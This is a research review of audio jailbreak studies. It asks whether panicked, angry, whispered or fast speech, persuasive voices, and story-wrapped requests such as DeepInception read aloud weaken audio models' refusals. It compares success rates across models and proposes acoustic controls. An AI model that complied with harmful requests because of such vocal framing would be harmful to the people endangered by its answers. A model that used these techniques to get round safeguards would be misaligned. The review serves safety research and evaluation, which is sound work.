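| Louder opening | +14.4 | +16.1 | −1.6 | −1.1 | +0.4 |

Machine noise raised both SALMONN models' rates more than laughter or screaming did. The simplest explanation is that almost any disturbance to the sound makes these models less safe, whether or not it expresses emotion. Across all nine models, laughter raised the average rate by 1.3 points, screaming by 3.0 and machine noise by 3.9. Among the seven other models, laughter and screaming lowered the average by about two points.

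The emotional recordings may also differ from the originals in the speaker's voice. Cheng and colleagues made the originals with Google's text-to-speech service but added the laughs and screams with a different system, Dia, which generates speech from a transcript. Changing the voice without adding emotion affected some models. For example, imitations of two male celebrities raised MiniCPM-o's rate by 7.9 and 6.4 points.

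MiniCPM-o gave fewer harmful answers after a scream, but in the experiment by Feng and colleagues it gave more in response to intensely angry speech. These results are compatible, since adding a scream to a recording is different from reading the whole sentence angrily. Raising the pitch of plain speech increased MiniCPM-o's rate of harmful answers by 7.9 points, while lowering the pitch had almost no effect. Some of the effect of intense anger could therefore come from its higher pitch alone.

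In *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, SALMONN 13B became less safe when the pitch rose or fell sharply, and more so when it rose. This also complicates an explanation suggested in *StyleBreak*, that models are more vulnerable to lower-pitched voices, such as those of men and elderly people.

Cheng and colleagues also tried 32 combinations of edits on each of 262 questions. Half of the combinations included a laugh or scream, and the other half included a celebrity's voice. When an attack on a question counted as successful if any of the 32 combinations worked, the success rate rose from 0.7% to 8.4% for GPT-4o Audio, from 13.3% to 48.8% for Qwen2-Audio and from 31.6% to 85.1% for SALMONN 7B.

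Extra attempts alone could explain these increases. At GPT-4o Audio's original rate of two harmful answers in 262, 32 independent attempts would have about a 22% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. Comparing the 16 emotional combinations with the other 16 and with 16 neutral recordings would make the search more informative.

In the 20-voice search in Feng and colleagues' 2026 survey, only 283 of the 2,000 recordings were in English. The emotional styles were cheerful, sad, whispering, calm, excited and serious, and did not include fear or anger. Feng and colleagues report each emotion's share of the successful recordings, but warn that these shares do not measure the effect of each emotion.

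### Persuasive voices in audio stories

The highest success rate in this area comes from *Now You Hear Me* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which reports that its attack succeeded on 98.26% of AdvBench requests with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The attack builds on AdvWave, which repeatedly paraphrases a request in response to the model's replies and reads each paraphrase aloud. The new attack also chooses a persuasive delivery and keeps the highest-scoring style in each of 30 rounds.

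The original attack, with the same number of rounds and a standard synthetic voice, already succeeded on 89.61% of the requests, so most of the success does not depend on persuasive delivery. The persuasive voices added at most 8.65 points, or 45 of the 520 requests. Yu and colleagues state that both versions had the same attack budget, but choosing the best style in each round may have given the new version more chances to succeed.

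The share due to emotion is even smaller, or at least impossible to separate. Yu and colleagues used authoritative, warm, urgent, playful and "emotive" voices. The emotive voice is calm and meant to appeal to empathy. None of the five expresses fear, grief or anger.

Yu and colleagues ran a second experiment that allows a fairer comparison. They used DeepInception, a text jailbreak that hides a request inside nested stories, and had a synthesiser read the same stories in a neutral voice and in each of the five styles. The table shows attack success rates averaged over three benchmarks.

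| Model | Neutral voice | Emotive voice | Average of all five styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 48.1% | 53.6% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 61.5% | 74.4% | 75.5% |

The gain from stylised delivery was 14 points for Qwen2.5-Omni, seven for GPT-4o Realtime and close to zero for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These figures average about seven points, but Yu and colleagues put the average gain at 10 to 20.

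Qwen2.5-Omni's gain may have little to do with refusals. When Yu and colleagues examined failed spoken-story attacks on it, the model had actually refused in only 13.1% of them. In the rest, it stopped too early, repeated itself endlessly or did both. A voice that helped the model finish its answers would raise the attack success rate even if the model refused just as often.

Tone of voice made little difference when requests were not wrapped in a story. Yu and colleagues read plain requests from JailbreakBench in neutral and urgent voices. The urgent voice raised the attack success rate from 1.0% to 1.6% with GPT-4o Realtime and from 4.3% to 5.6% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. On the 300 requests they list for that benchmark, that is about two and four extra answers, respectively. They report this as a relative increase of up to 30%.

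They also recorded people reading 20 of the stories, making this one of the few tests in this area that do not rely on synthetic speech. An authoritative reading succeeded on two more requests than a plain reading, with both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Twenty requests are too few to confirm an effect that small, and the test did not include an emotional reading.

### Developers' tests and newer voice models

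Developers publish little about tone of voice. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes converting the company's text safety tests to synthetic speech. The model's answers were safe 99% of the time for text and 100% for audio. OpenAI also compared three of its own voices with 27 recorded voices from people in many countries, and found no difference in the model's refusal behaviour. That comparison varied the speaker's identity and accent but not their emotion. The company warned that synthetic speech might miss differences in intonation and valence (how positive or negative a voice sounds), and that these could change the model's behaviour in practice.

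OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-Live has more speech tests but still no results by tone. On deliberately difficult recordings from real users, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 for handling requests about illicit behaviour, compared with 0.74 for the older Advanced Voice Mode. The recordings presumably include some angry and frightened speakers, but the card groups results only by topic. It is also unclear from the card whether the model received the original audio or a transcript. One of the topics, "emotional reliance", concerns users becoming dependent on the model, not how they sound. OpenAI's testers also tried childlike voices and audio distortions, but the card gives no success rates for either.

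Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), the model card for a voice model that takes audio directly, lists the kinds of safety evaluation the company ran. It gives scores for speech reasoning and conversation, but none for how refusals vary with the speaker's tone of voice.

Neither the system cards nor the outside studies below report how often GPT-Live, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live or GPT-Realtime-2, which OpenAI released in May 2026, refuse the same harmful request in different emotional voices. The evidence that emotion changes refusals of harmful requests therefore comes from older models. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tests whether a speaker's apparent age or sex affects safety, but not emotion, and uses the older Qwen2.5-Omni. *AOR-Bench* (2026) includes newer models and finds that emotion shifts over-refusal by a few points, but its requests are harmless. Qian and Li's *Prosody-driven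 Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026) is more relevant to how delivery compares with wording.

Newer systems may respond less to emotion. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) reports that current voice systems often act as if they had received only a transcript, even though they can mostly identify the speaker's emotion when asked. *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay* gives the example of a caller to the emergency services who cries while insisting everything is fine, and GPT-Realtime-2 ends the call. A system that ignores crying there might also ignore it when deciding whether to refuse a request. But a voice could still affect refusals through its sound alone, since machine noise made the SALMONN models less safe without expressing any emotion.

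## Does the voice matter more than the words?

In one experiment on Qwen2-Audio, the way a synthesiser delivered a harmful request mattered far more than emotional wording did. Qian and Li, in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, found that the model gave harmful answers to 38 of 95 requests read in a panicked voice, compared with four when a neutral voice read the same words and 11 when a flat voice read emotional wording. But fast and whispered speech worked nearly as well as panic, so emotion may not be the cause. An earlier study of the same model also found almost no effect of vocal emotion.

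### Six deliveries of the same words

Qian and Li took 100 seed requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, covering violence, illegal activities, hate speech, self-harm, misinformation and privacy violations. They used Microsoft's commercial speech synthesiser to produce each request in six deliveries. The neutral, panicked, angry, fast and whispered versions used one female voice. That voice could not go low enough for the commanding version, so they used a male voice, which means the effect of the commanding delivery cannot be separated from the effect of changing the speaker.

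The researchers equalised the loudness of the recordings and dropped five requests, three for speech that did not match the text closely enough, one for poor audio and one for being a duplicate. They counted an answer as harmful if at least two of three automated judges flagged it and it contained more than 50 tokens beyond any refusal.

| Delivery | Harmful answers (of 95) | Share |
|---|---|---|
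| Neutral | 4 | 4.2% |
| Panicked | 38 | 40.0% |
| Angry | 35 | 36.8% |
| Fast | 32 | 33.7% |
| Commanding (different speaker) | 29 | 30.5% |
| Whispered | 28 | 29.5% |
| At least one of the six | 44 | 46.3% |

Each request was tried once per delivery, so extra attempts cannot explain the gap between panic and neutral. Chance cannot explain it either, because McNemar's test would give a p-value below one in ten million even if none of the four neutral successes were among panic's 38. Typed requests also produced four harmful answers, the same number as neutral speech, so speech alone did not weaken the model's refusals.

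However, all these panicked recordings came from one synthetic speaker, so Qian and Li also had three people record the same 20 requests. The model gave harmful answers to 25 of 60 panicked recordings (42%) and 19 of 60 commanding ones (32%). These rates are close to the synthetic ones on Qwen2-Audio, presumably the model used in this test. Qian and Li give no count for neutral readings by the same people, so the test does not show how much the panic added. The 60 recordings in each style are also not independent, because they share 20 requests and three speakers.

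### GPT-4o and two other models

With GPT-4o, at least one of the six deliveries succeeded on 15 of the 95 requests. Qian and Li compare this 15.8% with 2.1% for neutral speech, but neutral speech had only one attempt per request, not six. They make similar comparisons for Gemini 2.0 Flash and SALMONN. The middle column below gives the success rate to expect from six independent attempts if delivery made no difference. It assumes each attempt succeeds at the model's control rate for typed requests or neutral speech, whichever is higher.

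| Model | Control, one attempt | Six independent attempts at that rate | Six deliveries pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.1% | 12% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.4% | 19% | 21.2% |
| SALMONN | 7.2% | 36% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 4.2% | 23% | 46.3% |

Only Qwen2-Audio clearly exceeds the expected rate. Delivery may still have some effect on the other three models, because six neutral recordings of each request would probably succeed less often than the middle column suggests, since they would tend to succeed on the same requests. The pooled figures cannot show whether delivery has this effect, and the paper has no results for single deliveries on those models.

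The Gemini and SALMONN percentages also cannot come from the same 95 requests, since no whole number out of 95 gives 21.2% or 39.8%. Qian and Li call these results descriptive support and base their main claims on the exact counts for Qwen2-Audio.

### Emotional words against an emotional voice

Qian and Li compared voice with wording in a two-by-two experiment on Qwen2-Audio. The emotional wording added urgency, anger or authority to a request without changing its meaning. The table shows how many of the 95 requests received a harmful answer.

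| | Neutral voice | Emotional voice |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain words** | 4 | 44 |
| **Emotional words** | 11 | 48 |

An emotional voice appears to add 40 successes when the wording is plain, while emotional wording adds seven in a neutral voice and four in an emotional one. Qian and Li conclude that prosody was the dominant factor.

The four cells are not all based on the same number of attempts. The 44 for an emotional voice is almost certainly a best-of-six count, because exactly 44 requests succeeded in at least one of the six deliveries and no single delivery succeeded on more than 38. The paper identifies the neutral cell with the neutral recordings in the earlier comparison, so that cell counts a single attempt. The paper does not state the number of attempts for the two cells with emotional words.

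The like-for-like comparison is between the 38 requests that succeeded with a panicked delivery and the 4 that succeeded with a neutral one. This reduces the effect of the voice from 40 requests to 34, which is still very large. Choosing panic after seeing that it was the most successful delivery slightly overstates the effect, but using anger's 35 would lead to the same conclusion.

The effect of the words is harder to correct. If emotional wording had one attempt per request, it added seven successes. If urgency, anger and authority each had an attempt, the wording may have added nothing, since at least one of three independent attempts at the neutral rate would succeed on about 12% of requests, or 11 or 12 of the 95. In both cases, the voice had a larger effect than the wording.

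Adding emotional words to an emotional voice raised the count from 44 to 48, with a reported p-value of 0.13. If that value came from McNemar's test, which Qian and Li use elsewhere, the added words gained four requests and lost none, since any losses offset by further gains would have produced a different p-value. A few extra attempts would create the same pattern, so the wording may not have caused even this small gain.

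The comparison between voice and wording was also somewhat uneven. Only one of the three kinds of wording, anger, expressed an emotion. In Panda and Rai's text experiment, angry wording did worse than plain wording, while fearful wording did slightly better. A fairer test would compare a panicked voice with panicked words and give each the same number of attempts.

*StyleBreak* also compares words and voice, with a different result for Qwen2-Audio. The table shows the attack success rates Li and colleagues measured for each model as they added emotional rewriting and then voices of varied emotion, age and gender.

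| Model | Plain speech | Emotional words added | Varied voices also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 10.0% | 15.3% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.0% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| MERaLiON | 4.0% | 20.5% | 35.1% |
| Ultravox | 4.0% | 5.4% | 14.8% |

For Qwen2-Audio, the emotional words added 5.3 points and the varied voices only 1.9, or about one request in the 50 tested. The words also added more than the voices for Qwen2.5-Omni and, narrowly, for MERaLiON, but the voices added more for Ultravox. The voices were tested only with the rewritten words, so they might have had a larger effect on their own. The results still show that the voice does not always matter more than the words, even for the same model.

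Qian and Li rebuilt *StyleBreak*, which combines emotional rewriting with varied voices. With six attempts per request, it succeeded on 27 of their 95 requests, while a single panicked recording of each request's plain words succeeded on 38. Their version of *StyleBreak* may differ from the original in ways that weakened it.

### Fast speech and whispers

In Qian and Li's experiment, panicked speech succeeded on 34 more requests than neutral speech, fast speech on 28 more, and whispering on 24 more. Fast speech and whispering are not emotions, yet they produced about four-fifths and seven-tenths of panic's increase. Panic's lead over fast speech may be due to chance, but its ten-request lead over whispering probably reflects a real difference.

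Part of panic's effect could be speed, because the panicked recordings were about a quarter faster than the neutral ones. But speed cannot explain the whole pattern, because the whispered and commanding versions were slower than neutral speech and also succeeded far more often. Pitch does not explain it either, since it was higher in the panicked version and lower in the commanding one.

The five deliveries all differ from an ordinary reading voice. That fits mismatched generalisation, the idea that refusals weaken on inputs unlike those in refusal training. Qian and Li similarly suggest that emotionally intense speech may be rare in safety training. The results give less support to the competing-objectives explanation, in which a frightened voice works because it sounds like a call for help. A fast or whispered voice might sound anxious to some listeners, but a commanding one does not sound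 like a plea.

Qwen2-Audio may not recognise these deliveries at all. Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, played audio models the same sentences spoken by four people in seven styles and asked them to describe the tone. Qwen2-Audio identified whispering 1.2% of the time and sadness 3.8%. Its accuracy across all seven styles was 19.7%, compared with 14.3% for random guessing. Qwen2.5-Omni, a related model that was also trained to produce speech, identified 94% of the whispers.

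Qwen2-Audio's descriptions of the speaker mostly followed the words. For one hostile sentence, it called the speaker angry or disgusted in six of the seven styles. So the 28 harmful answers to whispered requests probably do not depend on the model recognising a whisper and drawing conclusions about the speaker's situation.

A model can still react to a sound that it fails to name. Koduru and colleagues could identify the speaking style from Qwen2-Audio's internal activations with about 80% accuracy, so that information could influence whether the model refuses. Their seven styles did not include panic or anger, which the model may recognise more easily.

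### The same requests fail in every delivery

If success in one delivery were independent of success in the others, six deliveries would together succeed on most of the requests. The chance of at least one success is one minus the product of the six failure rates:

1 − (91/95 × 57/95 × 60/95 × 63/95 × 66/95 × 67/95) ≈ 0.88

That would be about 84 of the 95 requests. The actual number is 44 (46%), and the other 51 failed in every delivery.

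The overlap is even greater among the five deliveries in the same voice. Together they succeeded on 40 requests, only two more than panic alone. At least 30 of the 32 requests that succeeded in fast speech therefore also succeeded in panicked speech, as did at least 26 of the 28 that succeeded in a whisper. The commanding version, which used a different speaker, succeeded on the remaining four requests.

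Whether Qwen2-Audio gave a harmful answer therefore depended mostly on the request, provided the voice was not neutral. Among the 44 requests that succeeded at least once, the five non-neutral deliveries worked 74% of the time on average, from 64% for whispering to 86% for panic. If panic worked by evoking sympathy and fast speech worked some other way, we would expect the requests they succeeded on to overlap less. The overlap suggests that both exploit the same weakness, or that some requests are so close to the model's threshold for refusing that any unusual voice gets them answered.

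Other attacks in the same paper also succeeded on fewer than half the requests, even with many more attempts. One tried 7,000 altered recordings per request and succeeded on 41%, about the same as a single panicked reading. Another made 500 attempts per request and succeeded on 34%.

Success varied by topic, from 10 of 15 requests about self-harm to 4 of 14 involving hate speech. Qian and Li suggest that the model may treat a distressed voice as a sign of a crisis that calls for immediate help, which would explain the high rate for self-harm. But these counts combine all six deliveries, including fast and commanding speech, and differences this large between the six topics would arise by chance about 30% of the time.

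### Why did an earlier study find almost no effect?

The large effect of panic and anger on Qwen2-Audio conflicts with the emotion study by Feng and colleagues, in which the model's unsafe rate stayed between 1% and 3% for every emotion. Both studies kept the wording and speaker the same across the emotions compared here and tried each recording once.

| | Feng and colleagues | Qian and Li |
|---|---|---|
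| Requests | 520 from AdvBench | 95 from AdvBench and HarmBench |
| Synthesiser | CosyVoice 2, imitating acted clips | Microsoft's commercial service |
| Check on the recordings | People labelled the emotion | Acoustic measurements |
| Text sent with the audio | An instruction to respond to the speech | Not reported |
| Decoding | Most probable token each time | Not reported |
| Judge | GPT-4o | Majority of three automated judges |
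| Neutral speech | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| Fearful or panicked speech | 1.5% | 40.0% |
| Angry speech | 1.2% | 36.8% |

The neutral rates are fairly close, so any explanation has to account for a difference in how the model responded to emotional speech. A general tendency to comply more in one study would not be enough.

The judges are unlikely to be the cause. In the study by Feng and colleagues, only 5.5% of Qwen2-Audio's answers to fearful speech and 3.0% of its answers to angry speech lacked a refusal phrase, so even a judge that called all of those answers harmful would have produced rates far below 40%. In Qian and Li's study, the three judges' majority verdict agreed well with human labels on 200 answers (kappa of 0.76). That would be unlikely if most of the 38 successes recorded for panic were false alarms, although Qian and Li balanced the sample by topic and did not report the judges'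 errors for each delivery.

The choice of requests could matter more. The model may refuse AdvBench's blunt commands in any voice, while some HarmBench requests may be closer to the threshold between refusal and compliance. Qian and Li do not report how many requests came from each benchmark or how the results differed between them. They could check this explanation without running the model again by splitting the results for their 95 requests by source. A large effect of panic within the AdvBench requests would count against this explanation.

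The recordings also differed. Judging by average request length and duration, Feng and colleagues' fearful speech was about 6% faster than their neutral speech, compared with 23% for the panicked speech in the later study. Their listeners recognised the fear, but it may have sounded closer to an ordinary voice. Higher intensity did not close the gap. Qwen2-Audio's unsafe rate was highest for sadness, and even then it never rose above 3.5% at any intensity.

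Other researchers' results cast doubt on the idea that speed has a simple effect. When Cheng and colleagues played their more explicit questions at 1.5 times normal speed, Qwen2-Audio's attack success rate rose by 1.1 points, from 16.8%. Slowing the questions to half speed lowered it by 4.4 points. In Qian and Li's study, the fast delivery was about 1.6 times as fast as the neutral one, and the rate rose by 29.5 points. A sped-up recording sounds different from speech synthesised at a fast pace, but such a large gap between their effects is surprising.

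The brand of synthesiser also usually matters little when the speech is neutral. Peng and colleagues measured a success rate of 7.3% for attacks on Qwen2-Audio with their standard recordings, and between 6.9% and 7.7% with three other synthesisers or human speakers. A set of male and female voices raised the rate to 15.4%, so particular voices can make a difference. In Qian and Li's human recordings, panicked speakers succeeded about as often as the synthetic voice. This is evidence against the effect being due to a fault peculiar to Microsoft's synthesiser, but the lack of neutral readings weakens it.

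The remaining possible explanations are the text sent with the audio and the decoding method. *StyleBreak* gives a reason to take both seriously. Li and colleagues tested the same model as Feng and colleagues, with the same synthesiser and requests from the same benchmark, but their non-refusal rate for plain synthetic speech was 58%, against 6.9% in the emotion study. For typed requests, the rates were only 2.5% and 1.0%. Because the gap appears mainly when the model receives speech, the choice of requests and the list of refusal phrases probably explain little of it.

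Li and colleagues paired each recording with a text instruction to answer the question in the audio without repeating it, and used default settings. Feng and colleagues used a different instruction and always took the most probable token. Either difference could have changed how often the model refused. The reference voices also differed, so the comparison does not isolate a single cause.

The results for SALMONN also suggest that the studies' set-ups differ in important ways. Feng and colleagues measured an unsafe rate of 34% for SALMONN 7B with neutral speech, and Cheng and colleagues measured a success rate of 31% with different questions. Qian and Li, who don't specify the model's size, report control rates of only 5% to 7%, so their set-up did not simply make every model look less safe.

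The accompanying text and the decoding method are the best differences to test first, because Feng and colleagues have released their recordings and no new ones are needed. Another team could play the neutral, fearful and angry versions to Qwen2-Audio with each study's instruction and with no text, once always taking the most probable token and once using the default decoding settings. If the model gave harmful answers to fearful speech far more often than to neutral speech under only some of these settings, the two studies would no longer conflict, because the effect of emotion would depend on how the experimenter set up the model.

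If fearful speech still made no difference under any of the settings, the most likely explanations would be the recordings and the requests. Qian and Li have withheld their dataset and code to prevent misuse, but they could test their own recordings with the instruction, decoding method and judge from the earlier study and publish only the counts. They could also use their synthesiser to read the AdvBench requests that Feng and colleagues used, which would separate the effect of the speech from that of the requests.

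## Which controls separate emotion from acoustic artifacts?

The best way to separate emotion from acoustic artifacts is to change one while holding the other as steady as possible. An experimenter can give a neutral voice the pitch, speed and loudness of a frightened one, or remove those features from the frightened voice, as long as listeners still hear fear. None of the experiments described so far did both, so nobody knows why panicked, fast and whispered speech all weakened Qwen2-Audio's refusals.

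No control fully separates emotion from acoustic features, because listeners recognise fear partly from pitch, speed and loudness, and removing those cues would probably remove the fear too. But experimenters can test whether a fast, high voice weakens a model's refusals when listeners hear no emotion in it, and whether a fearful voice still weakens them when it is slow and quiet.

### What changes when a synthesiser adds emotion

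Many speech synthesisers copy an emotion from a short reference recording. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied one of them, IndexTTS2, in *Tracing a Sparse Emotion-Control Circuit in LLM-Based Text-to-Speech*. They made pairs of recordings with the same words and speaker setting but different emotion references. They traced most of the reference's effect inside the model to 23 to 27 components per emotion, about 5% of those they considered. Copying these components' activity between the neutral and emotional versions changed pitch, energy and spectral brightness (how much of the sound lies at high frequencies). An experimenter who asks such a system for anger therefore gets several acoustic changes at once, even with the words and speaker fixed.

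*Causal Prosody Mediation for Text-to-Speech* (Mohanty, 2026) tries to make emotion affect speech only through duration, pitch and energy. It builds on FastSpeech2, a synthesiser that predicts these three features before it produces the sound. During training, Mohanty changes the emotion label at the final stage while keeping the features fixed, and penalises the model if the output changes. Mohanty warns that simpler systems with an emotion label might alter the speaker's timbre or add distortion.

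Recordings made this way would suit a jailbreak experiment because the experimenter would know which features carry the emotion and could copy them onto neutral speech. However, the method assumes that duration, pitch and energy capture everything emotion does to a voice, which Mohanty lists as a limitation. A frightened person's voice may also tremble or turn breathy.

The table lists the main changes that can accompany an emotional recording, with a check for each.

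| What can change | Check | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Measure its average and range in both versions | Measurements of whispered speech are unreliable |
| Speed | Count syllables per second, leaving out pauses | Two recordings with the same average can have different rhythms |
| Loudness | Set all recordings to the same average loudness | A shout still sounds like a shout when turned down |
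| Duration | Trim silence at both ends, and pad a neutral copy to the same length | The added silence may have its own effect |
| Voice identity | Compare the versions with speaker-recognition software | Emotion itself makes a speaker harder to recognise |
| Clipping (peaks cut off because the signal is too strong) | Look for flattened peaks before adjusting the loudness | Turning the recording down leaves the distortion in place |
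| Synthesis glitches | Ask listeners to mark buzzing, skipped sounds and odd pronunciation | A model may react to faults that people don't notice |
| Intelligibility | Transcribe each recording and count the errors | The target model may hear different words |

Voice identity needs particular care because a speaker's accent, age and sex can affect whether a jailbreak succeeds, even when the speech isn't emotional. In their survey of audio jailbreaks, Feng and colleagues describe research in which attacks in synthetic non-native accents succeeded more often than those in native accents. If a synthesiser's angry voice also has a slightly different accent, the effect of the accent could be mistaken for an effect of anger.

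### Matching loudness

Loudness normalisation multiplies a whole recording by one number so that its average loudness reaches a set level. Engineers usually give the level in LUFS, a decibel scale that weights frequencies roughly as human hearing does.

Loudness alone can change what an audio model does. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested six audio models that rate speech quality. They set 80 recordings to the same loudness, then made copies that differed only in volume. All five models that could compare two recordings tended to prefer a copy six decibels louder, with an average preference of 0.578, where 0.5 means no preference. Rating speech is a different task from refusing a request, but a louder opening also made the SALMONN models less safe in *Jailbreak-AudioBench*.

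Normalisation corrects only the average. Angry speech may still vary more in volume from word to word and have more energy at high frequencies. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) sets out three checks for researchers who want to know whether a model's internal activations contain emotion:

1. Predict the emotion from simple acoustic measurements alone.
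2. Remove from the activations whatever those measurements can explain, and see how much harder the emotion is to predict.
3. Equalise the loudness of every recording and repeat the analysis.

A similar analysis could work for refusals. The experimenter would predict harmful answers from pitch, speed and loudness, then test whether adding emotion as a predictor improves the prediction. This requires recordings in which emotion and sound do not always go together, such as quiet anger and loud joy, because no statistical correction can separate anger from loudness if every angry recording is loud.

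### Checking the words and the emotion

The usual measure of intelligibility is word error rate, which compares a speech recogniser's transcript with the intended text:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the intended text

Harmful requests in benchmarks are often about a dozen words long, and one wrong word in 12 gives an error rate of 8%. Qian and Li's limit of under 5% therefore allows no errors in a request of 20 words or fewer. A limit of 10% would accept a 12-word request even if the recogniser got the key noun wrong, because the formula counts that error the same as a missing "the". Reading the errors is more informative than looking only at the percentage.

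A separate speech recogniser does not show which words the target model recognised, because it may correctly infer an unclear word from context when the target model does not. To check, the experimenter can ask the target model to repeat the words in a separate conversation. Some models may refuse to repeat a harmful request, so harmless sentences of similar length in the same voices make a useful second test.

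People also need to check whether the speech conveys the intended emotion. *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge* (2026) had three listeners label the emotion in synthetic speech, and their majority choice matched the intended emotion only 64.6% of the time. Their agreement was moderate (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.54, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). When the listeners heard a different emotion, the synthetic speech still resembled its reference recording, so the original acting may have been ambiguous. If a study grouped such recordings by intended emotion, about a third of the labels would not match the listeners' majority choice.

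Listeners should judge the neutral recordings as well as the emotional ones, because a recording that a researcher calls neutral may not sound neutral to everyone. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, five listeners heard the intended distress, fear or sarcasm in all 15 judgements of the emotional clips. They also reported it in four of 15 judgements of the matched neutral clips.

### Comparisons that can decide between the two explanations

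Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 4% of requests in a neutral voice and 40% in a panicked one. The table shows what each explanation predicts when the experimenter adds a control.

| Control | If emotion is the cause | If an artifact is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated neutral recordings, with equal attempts | Fewer harmful answers than with panic | Also fewer, unless ordinary variation between recordings is enough |
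| Neutral speech altered to match panic's pitch, speed and energy | Close to 4%, if it still sounds neutral | Close to 40% |
| Panicked speech with those features flattened | Close to 40%, if it still sounds frightened | Close to 4% |
| Neutral speech with a written note that the speaker is frightened | Above 4% | Close to 4% |
| A transcript of each recording, sent as text | No difference between the two voices | A difference, if misheard words are the artifact |
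| Harmless requests in the same voices | Answers remain relevant and complete | Answers get worse, if the sound is hard to follow |
| Several synthesis systems | A similar effect wherever listeners hear fear | An effect with only some systems |
| Human actors reading both versions | The effect remains | The effect disappears, if synthesis faults caused it |

Repeated neutral recordings come first because they show whether there is anything to explain.

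The most direct test of pitch, speed and energy is to alter them in the neutral recordings. In Qian and Li's experiment, panicked speech ran at 185 words per minute, against 150 for neutral speech, and its pitch varied 2.4 times as much. Researchers could raise the neutral recordings to that speed and pitch variation, first separately and then together, since the features may have an effect only in combination. Listeners would need to confirm that the altered recordings do not sound panicked.

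Editing a recording also adds distortion, so a fair baseline is processed with the same software, for example by raising the pitch and then lowering it again. Both versions then carry similar traces of editing. An experimenter who flattens panicked speech needs the same kind of baseline.

Another control compares emotions that sound alike but mean different things. Fear and excitement can both make a voice fast and high. If a frightened voice weakens refusals because it sounds like a call for help, an excited voice with the same pitch, speed and loudness should have less effect. If both voices weaken refusals equally, those shared acoustic features are a more likely cause than the fear.

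Describing the speaker's emotion in writing tests whether a model would treat it as relevant if it knew about it. *DEAF* (2026), a benchmark of how faithfully audio models use sound, includes prompts that correctly state how the speaker sounds. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses written cues to test requests that are harmless as worded but call for caution because of the speaker. In one task, an agitated person asks about using a freshly sharpened knife. Strong text models responded appropriately when the transcript described the speaker. Leading audio models could usually identify such cues when asked, but often failed to act on them when they were only audible.

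*Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) tests a model on two versions of a transcript, one labelled with the correct emotions and the other with the emotions the model identified from the audio. Comparing the model's decisions on the two versions shows how much its mistakes about emotion affect those decisions.

For harmful requests, comparing the written note with a panicked voice provides some evidence but can't settle the question. If the voice increases harmful answers and the note does not, an acoustic artifact becomes a more likely explanation. But a short note may convey panic less strongly than the voice, or may make the model more likely to refuse. If both increase harmful answers, they may do so for different reasons.

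Sending transcripts as text can reveal whether a recogniser transcribes the two voices differently and whether the wording already suggests an emotion. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, a text model given only the words never labelled the speaker distressed or frightened, but labelled the speaker sarcastic in five of 20 runs.

Testing harmless requests shows whether an emotional voice makes the model less competent. If a model such as SALMONN 7B also gives irrelevant answers to cooking questions asked in an angry voice, fewer refusals of harmful requests may only mean that it has trouble following the speech.

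Using several synthesisers guards against faults in any one of them. Huo and colleagues used four synthesisers with different designs to test loudness, but used human speech to test emotion. They took 800 recordings in which ten people each read the same 20 sentences in neutral, happy, sad and angry voices, then equalised the loudness and trimmed the silence at each end. A jailbreak study could do the same, but actors would have to record the harmful requests. Human speech removes synthesis faults but keeps the natural differences in pitch and speed, so it does not replace the altered recordings.

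### Do audio models hear emotion at all?

Many audio models are poor at naming emotion from a voice. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces LISTEN, a benchmark built to distinguish what models learn from words and what they learn from sound. Its 7,939 multiple-choice questions cover four situations: neutral words in an emotional voice, words and voice that match, words and voice that conflict, and sounds without words, such as laughs and sighs. The table shows how often five audio models named the right emotion from sound alone in the two situations where the words didn't help.

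| Model | Neutral words, emotional voice | No words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 34.0% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 29.3% | 21.0% |
| Baichuan-Omni 1.5 | 16.5% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9% | 15.7% |
| *Random guessing* | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| *Always choosing the commonest emotion* | 16.9% | 32.6% |

The models tended to answer "neutral" when the words carried no emotion or there were no words. For sounds without words, every model was less accurate than always guessing the most common emotion. Adding a transcript of the neutral words lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 34.0% to 19.8% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 34.9% to 41.7%.

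A model that often answers "neutral" can score well by accident, so Chen and colleagues calculated a baseline for each model:

expected accuracy = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₖqₖ

Here p is how often the model gives each of the k possible answers, and q is how often that answer is correct. When Gemini 2.5 Pro read only the neutral transcripts, its score and its baseline were both 96.6%, because "neutral" was always the right answer. With the emotional voices, it scored 34.9% against a baseline of 12.8%, so it did use some information from the sound.

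Newer systems can do better. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* found that GPT-Realtime-2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus reliably detected distress, fear and sarcasm when asked. This test was easier because it used yes-or-no questions about three clearly acted scenes, so it does not show that the systems would do as well on LISTEN.

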